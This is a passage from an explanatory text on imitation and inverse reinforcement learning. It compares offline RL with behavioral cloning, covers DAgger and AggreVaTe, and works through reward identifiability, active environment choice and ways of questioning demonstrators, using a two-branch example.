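*Offline reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to whole sequences of decisions. The learner gets a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states and cannot try anything new. In the two-branch example, it finds a reward of 2 at the end of the left branch. Working backwards with the discount factor of 0.9, it assigns values of 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and 1.31 to the earlier states on that branch, 1.18 to going left at the fork, and 0 to everything on the right. The learned policy goes left on every trip and collects twice as much reward as the demonstrator.

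Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked when such methods beat simple copying. They call a state non-critical if a large set of actions there are nearly as good as the best one:

max Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε/H for every action a in the set

Q* is the value of an action if every later choice is the best possible, ε is a small tolerance, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task. The remaining actions fall short by clearly more.

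Kumar and colleagues prove that a suitable offline method does at least about as well as cloning if critical states take up no more than 1/H of the time, or roughly one step per run. The proof requires enough good actions in the other states and a record that contains every action in every state a minimum number of times. The offline method's advantage comes entirely from the non-critical states, where rewards let it settle quickly on any good action while a clone uses up data trying to match the expert's choice among them. The analysis also assumes that the record visits states as often as the best policy would, and under that assumption the two methods do equally well at critical states.

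For a demonstrator who gets a critical state wrong, another of their results is more relevant. It uses a number C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the record contains it. At the fork, the best policy always goes left and the demonstrator does so half the time, so C* is 2. If the demonstrator went left on 1% of trips, it would be 100, and if they never did, it would be infinite. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best possible result is at most

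cloning: (C* − 1) × H/2 + |S| × H/N

offline learning: √(C* × |S| × H/N) + C* × |S| × H/N

Here |S| is the number of states, N is the size of the record, and total rewards are scaled to be at most 1. More data shrink both terms for offline learning, but the first term for cloning stays the same unless C* is 1. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that a clone must do badly, but at the fork it does, and it keeps earning 0.59.

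When C* is 1, the demonstrator already acts optimally. Kumar and colleagues prove that in this case every learning method has a shortfall of at least about |S| × H/N on some task. Cloning achieves this bound, apart from logarithmic factors. All of the shortfall comes from states missing from the record, where both methods can only guess. Rewards can't help without further assumptions about how states resemble each other.

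The table gives success rates from their experiments on three simulated robot tasks, which used scripted experts and equal amounts of data. The offline method was conservative Q-learning, which keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions that the data hardly cover. The noisy data included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline learning, expert data | Offline learning, noisy data |
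|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp an object | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an obstacle, open a drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The increases from 33.2% to 92.4% and from 14.5% to 85.7% each reflect changes to both the data and the method. The middle column partly separates the two effects. In the hardest task, changing the method added 9 percentage points, and then changing the data added 62. So most of the improvement depended on training data that included mistakes and their results. The comparison doesn't include a clone trained on the noisy data, and it can't show how much of the gain came from critical choices.

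Offline learning also needed careful tuning. Untuned, it did worse than cloning on expert data in two of the three tasks. On four tasks demonstrated by people, the tuned method scored 78% to cloning's 71% at hammering and 74% to 73% at turning a pen, but 79% to 86% at opening a door, and neither method ever relocated an object. These results are weak evidence for any advantage over cloning on good human demonstrations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trying cloning first in any such project. If a more complex method can't beat it, the recorded data may not contain enough information to improve on the demonstrator, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

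### Robots that learn from their own results

Recent robot systems add outcomes to demonstrations on a much larger scale. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model is first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

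A second network, the value function, learns from these labels to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The researchers use it to compute each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better things went after the action than the value function predicted. They train the robot on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that marks whether each action had a high advantage. When the robot performs a task, they set that input to "high".

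At the fork, going left has a positive advantage and going right a negative one, so the robot would learn to associate the "high" mark with going left. The advantage calculation adds up rewards over a limited number of steps, then uses the value function to estimate the rest. If the branches look the same to the cameras, the value function can't distinguish them, so the counted steps have to reach the prize.

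On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. These results show that outcome labels are practical for real robots. However, the gains came from a mix of better choices, fewer slips and higher speed, and nobody measured how much came from correcting the arbitrary choices people made in their demonstrations.

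Ordinary attempts contain few serious failures, so the robot gets little evidence about how to handle them. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately causes slips, displaces objects, and records the recoveries. It compares its results with those of Physical Intelligence's method and treats the two as complementary. Deliberately creating rare critical states could save many trips.

### Asking what an action costs

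A learner that can interact with an expert can collect useful variation instead of waiting for it to appear by accident. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, the best-known interactive method. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each state it reached, and the engineers add these answers to the data and retrain the learner. This teaches the learner to recover from its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely show.

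If the loss per step is at most 1, a clone that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can lose up to T² × ε over T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10. Under suitable conditions, DAgger reduces the loss to roughly u × T × ε, or 0.1 × u in this example, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert then takes over. This value is small when mistakes are easy to repair and large when there is a critical state. But DAgger doesn't measure u. It only asks the expert for more actions, and at the fork the expert would just make another arbitrary choice.

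*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car near a cliff. DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad, so the learner may adopt a policy of driving off the cliff if the expert just goes straight after that, which is easy to imitate.

AggreVaTe learns to predict the total penalty that follows each action. The learner runs its current policy up to a random moment and tries an action. The expert then takes over until the end, and the engineers record the total penalty from that moment on. After many trials, the learner trains a policy to choose the actions with the lowest predicted penalty.

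At the fork, only trials to the left end with the prize, so the learner goes left. The method also works on a fixed habit because it deliberately tries the other option, unlike SCRIM, which makes only small disturbances.

Ross and Bagnell mention that the expert could provide the cost directly instead of acting it out. That would take much less effort, but the short-sighted demonstrator would report the same value for both branches. The cost therefore has to come from what actually happens, and each trial gives a result for only one action. Ross and Bagnell say that trying actions at random is inefficient, and at the edge of a real cliff it would also be unacceptable.

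The learner can end up better than the expert. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes AggreVaTe as roughly one step of policy improvement, starting from the expert's policy. It also shows that DAgger is the special case of AggreVaTe in which the penalty for an action is its distance from the expert's action.

One step of improvement may not be enough if the expert also chooses arbitrarily later. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that right always gives a reward of 3, while left leads to a second fork where the expert gets 4 or 0 equally often. AggreVaTe goes right, because left is worth only 2 on average when the expert makes the second choice. Full offline reinforcement learning assumes the best second choice, so it values left at 4 and goes left. Kumar and colleagues found a similar advantage for repeated improvement over a single step when they trained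 systems on noisy records of Atari games.

The reverse problem arises when the expert is far more skilled than the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road between cliffs and a longer, safer one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so its measured outcomes are good. A learner that can't drive as precisely will take that road and eventually fall off.

### When the outcome itself misleads

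All these methods can lead to the wrong conclusion if the recorded result is incomplete. In another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step, but taking it even once brings a large penalty at the end. If there are five steps and the penalty is 20, a learner that sees only the first five rewards counts 5 for being greedy and 0 for being patient, when the true totals are −15 and 0. The learner would become confident in the wrong option even if the choices were random and the record were enormous.

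Waiting longer for results would help, but later results are usually noisier, so engineers need more cases. They can limit the extra work by following only a random sample to the end. In the basic example above, about 200 complete trips would be enough to check a conclusion drawn from the early results of 10,000 trips. When no single number measures the result, people can judge each case in hindsight, as in the shopping experiment with simulated outcomes.

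Choosing what to measure takes knowledge of the setting. Emanuel and colleagues counted violent crime charges rather than convictions because mental illness can make a person unfit to stand trial, so hospitalization might affect convictions without affecting violence. Charges have a similar flaw, since doctors may hospitalize someone for a threat that would otherwise have led to a charge. But that would make hospitalization look better than it is, so this flaw can't explain the increase they found. For deaths, they used the medical examiner's findings because other doctors often record the wrong cause on death certificates.

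Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate of how bad an action's later consequences are, such as knowing that driving off a cliff is very bad, may improve a policy. This is convincing when the estimate at least ranks the options correctly. In the greedy example the estimate ranks them wrongly, so a clone of a patient demonstrator would do better than a system trained on the early rewards.

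Finally, even a complete record of consequences doesn't show how much each one matters to the person concerned. If one arm gave slightly more antibodies and the other less soreness, a trial could measure both differences precisely, but somebody would still have to ask patients which they preferred.

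## Changing the environment and questioning the demonstrator

An engineer who knows where two options lead, but not how much the demonstrator would value each result, can bring the results closer and watch what the demonstrator does. In the two-branch example, suppose the engineer shortens both branches from five steps to one. The demonstrator can now see the prize, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to them at the fork, so they go left with probability

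1/(1 + e^(−1.8)) = 0.86

If they go left on 86 of 100 trips, the learner can work backwards to the value of the prize:

R = log(86/14)/0.9 = 2.02

The standard error is about 0.3. A planner given the original branch length of five steps discounts the estimate by 0.9⁵, gets 1.19 for going left, and goes left on every trip. It earns twice as much as the demonstrator without any record of how the five-step trips ended.

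This works only if the planner has the correct dynamics. If it has the two branches reversed, it will go right every time and earn 0, even though it has learned the value of the prize correctly. The demonstrator must also value the prize for the same reasons in both versions. Finally, somebody must be able to bring the consequence within view, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for antibody levels 14 months after an injection. The engineers could show the nurse a chart of those levels instead, but only if they already had the results.

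The experiment also separates some of the possible reasons for the original even split.

| Reason for the even split at five steps | Goes left when the prize is one step away |
|---|---|
| Doesn't look five steps ahead | 86% |
| Doesn't care about rewards that far away | 86% |
| Dislikes going left by exactly enough to cancel the prize | 65% |
| Wrongly believes that neither branch has a prize | 50%, or 86% if the prize is now visible |

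So 100 trips would usually be enough to rule out a dislike of going left, but not to show whether the demonstrator overlooks distant rewards or doesn't care about them.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much a learner can find out about a person's rewards by choosing the environments the person acts in. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity remains whatever the learner observes. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to the reward in every state, never changes what an optimal person does, and a reward that is the same everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity exists only because the person never faced a choice that would resolve it. For example, someone in a maze who always takes the shortest path to square x may value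 only x, or may also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is far away and y is close, the person's new route can show how the two compare.

If the experimenter can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows like log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The experimenter first pairs up the states, and the person chooses whether to stay in one or move to its partner. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst. For every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible odds for each gamble until the gamble is worth the same as staying, to within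 ε. One experiment can test all the states at once, so 1,000 states and an error of 0.01 require only about 27 experiments.

Real experimenters have fewer options, so Amin and Singh also analyse a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. At each step, it picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5.

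The unrestricted procedure would suit the short-sighted demonstrator because it puts the states being compared one step away. It wouldn't suit a nurse who can't observe antibody levels, since she would choose arbitrarily between "high antibodies" and "low antibodies" however close they were. Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally, and they explicitly guarantee nothing for someone whose reward is constant, because that person may do anything. The nurse cares about her patients, but her choices would be just as arbitrary. The procedure would still treat each one as a comparison and name a best state and a worst one.

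### Two environments or two people

For demonstrators who follow the softmax model, two environments can be enough. As Cao and colleagues showed, one environment leaves a free number for every state. Suppose a learner has only two unknowns in the two-branch example, the prize R at the end of the left branch and an immediate reward b for going left. A demonstrator with full foresight would provide two equations:

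five steps: b + 0.59R = 1.18

one step: b + 0.90R = 1.80

The first equation alone allows a prize of 2 with no immediate reward, or an immediate reward of 1.18 with no prize. Only R = 2 and b = 0 satisfy both equations.

In general, the learner can adjust the rewards in each environment by potential shaping without changing the behaviour there. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if no adjustment works in both, apart from adding a constant. Formally, let w and w̃ be functions that assign a number to each state. The condition is that

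w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

only if at least one of the two functions is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment, which may have different dynamics, a different discount factor or both. Observing the full policies in such a pair determines the reward up to a constant, or shows that no single reward fits both.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action, the engineer writes the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ hold the probabilities of moving between states. The engineer then stacks the resulting blocks for all the actions. The data determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank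 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The condition extends to three or more experts.

When two experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, watching them can identify the reward at every step only if the differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank |S| − 1. The two-branch example has eleven states, so the required rank is 10, but the actual rank is 1 because only the fork offers a choice. Watching a patient and an impatient traveller therefore wouldn't identify the reward at every step, though it could identify R and b if those were the only unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that limiting the reward to a few known features makes identification easier.

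Rolland and colleagues also describe a case in which no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. If part of the state changes independently of everything else, including people's actions, behaviour can't reveal all the rewards attached to it. For instance, someone may hate rain, but their behaviour may not show it because nothing they do affects whether it rains. This needn't matter for planning, and they give conditions under which a reward that the data don't fully determine still produces the best policy in a new environment.

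### When the choice model fails in every environment

These theorems make things worse if the learner applies them to the short-sighted demonstrator without modelling their foresight. The five-step record now gives a gap of 0, while the one-step record still gives 1.8:

b + 0.59R = 0

b + 0.90R = 1.80

The solution is R = 5.8 and b = −3.4. The learner concludes that the demonstrator strongly dislikes going left and values the prize almost three times as much as they really do. This reward fits both records perfectly, so the engineer sees no sign of the error. If a later task has branches of ten steps, a system that maximizes this reward will go right, because the discounted prize no longer outweighs the supposed dislike. The one-step record alone would have given the correct answer.

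The result is different if the engineer can offer only long branches, say of five and eight steps. The demonstrator splits evenly both times, and the two equations have only one solution, R = 0 and b = 0. With the five-step record alone, the learner could still have believed in a prize offset by a dislike. With both records, it wrongly rules out the prize. In a larger environment, if the demonstrator takes every action equally often in every state of a value-distinguishing pair, Cao and colleagues' theorem likewise leaves only a constant reward.

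### Choosing the most useful environment

Collecting expert demonstrations takes more effort than changing a simulator, so a learner should choose its environments carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method with guarantees for doing this. The learner first tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly asks for demonstrations in the environment where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty that affects performance.

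After the first phase, the worst shortfall across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Making more environments available can lengthen the first phase but doesn't slow this later decline. In any other environment, part of the shortfall may never disappear, because the best policy there may depend on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

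In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The advantage depends on how the environments differ. In a test where they all revealed the same information, choosing among them brought no benefit.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, and the learner concluded that all the squares within reach had the same reward. This was correct because the simulated experts followed the softmax model with full foresight. But a short-sighted person would also wander at random in an open maze if the goals were too far away, and the same conclusion would then be wrong.

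The learner would also misjudge which environments are worth using. Under the softmax model, the information that one trip gives about R is p(1 − p) times the square of the prize's discount, where p is the predicted chance of going left. At R = 2, this is 0.063 for the five-step fork and 0.099 for the one-step version. The learner would expect a five-step trip to be about 64% as informative as a one-step trip, but the five-step trip actually gives no information about R.

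The method allows for slightly mistaken experts, but only if a single reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment. Here, the only reward that explains both the five-step and the one-step records has a prize of 5.8 and a penalty of 3.4, which is too far from the true reward for the allowance to apply. Even for the experts the method does cover, more demonstrations can't remove the loss caused by their mistakes.

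### Asking about a neglected goal

Changing the environment is often harder than asking a question. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for deciding what to ask. A person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

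The method uses a version of the softmax model with a separate attention level for each feature of the task:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature i over the whole movement τ, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is 0, θᵢ drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations have the same probability whatever the value of θᵢ. The model can therefore represent missing information, which an ordinary softmax model would treat as indifference.

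High variation in a feature suggests that the demonstrator gave it little attention. Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features to judge what counts as high. The robot then names the feature that the person most probably neglected and asks for more demonstrations. For example, it might say that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop. It gives the named feature more weight when it learns from the new demonstrations. Calinon and colleagues' robot would have treated the same variation as a sign that it did not need to control the feature closely.

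Twelve people tested the questions on a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. On a normalized scale, scores for the learned rewards rose by 0.021 when participants were told the feature, but fell by 0.018 after a plain request and by 0.016 after they watched the robot. The differences were statistically significant.

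Most of this gain came from the weighting. The researchers used it only in the explanation condition, because that was the only one where they knew what they had asked people to attend to. Without the weighting, the score in that condition fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied it to all three conditions, the remaining differences were no longer significant. The explanation still changed what people did. People who received it mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, while those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

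The task in the study was easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told everyone all four goals in advance, including keeping away from the laptop, and the explanation always named the right feature. So the study tested whether a question can direct attention to something people already know matters. At the fork, the robot would notice the variation and say it was unsure which way to go. The demonstrator would think about it, still see no difference, and split evenly again. The robot would then give these new trips more weight, assuming that the person had now considered the matter, and would wrongly treat what it had suspected was neglect as evidence of indifference. A nurse who always uses the left arm wouldn't prompt a question, because her choices don't vary.

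### Changing how people compare

Engineers can also change the questions they ask when people compare clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's answers fit the formula the learning algorithm assumes. All participants first learned the rules and rewards of a driving game.

In the first experiment, one group of 39 people saw the total reward in each clip, another of 43 saw each clip's regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Both kinds of display made the answers fit the intended formula significantly better, but they used the true reward, which engineers don't normally have. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with 10 people in each group. This training also improved the fit in the same game. When people moved to a new game, the training still had a significant effect for total reward but not for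 regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them.

The third experiment changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that reflected "better decision-making". With nine people per group, the effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes shifted answers significantly. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to expected results instead moved answers significantly towards regret. Engineers should therefore test a new wording before relying on it.

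At the fork, a judge who knows about the prize would choose each of the four-step clips equally often if asked about immediate outcomes, but would usually choose left if asked about good decisions. The wording of the question would make no difference to a judge who doesn't know about the prize.

Letting people select only one option can also hide information. The economist Georgios Gerasimou has tested a format in which they may select several. This can help separate indifference from indecision if people face related sets of options. In Chang's dessert test, for example, somebody who can't compare the sorbet and the pie may still select both after cream is added to the pie. But like Savage's bonus, this format would show only that the short-sighted demonstrator is indifferent between the branches, not that they are missing a prize.

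### Explanations people invent

Asking the demonstrator why they went left may not reveal the real reason, because people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On three of the 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. Some of their explanations mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

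The same group repeated the experiment in a supermarket with jam and tea, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Neither experiment shows that people usually invent their reasons. The participants may not have cared much which face or jam they chose, so the results are more relevant to arbitrary choices, where the person has no reason to report.

Inventing a reason for a choice can do more harm than giving no reason. Suppose a nurse uses the patient's left arm because of the chair, but explains that most patients are right-handed and would rather have a sore left arm. This sounds sensible, so an engineer adds a preference for the non-dominant arm to the robot's reward. The robot then switches to the right arm for left-handed patients, which the nurse never did.

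It is safer to ask the demonstrator what they know about the consequences. Someone at the fork who can't explain their choice can still say truthfully that they don't know what lies at the end of either branch. The learner should then stop treating their even split as evidence that the branches are equally good. If the engineer does know what lies there, they can describe both endings and ask which one the demonstrator prefers, which has much the same effect as shortening the branches. If nobody knows, someone has to follow both branches to the end to find out.
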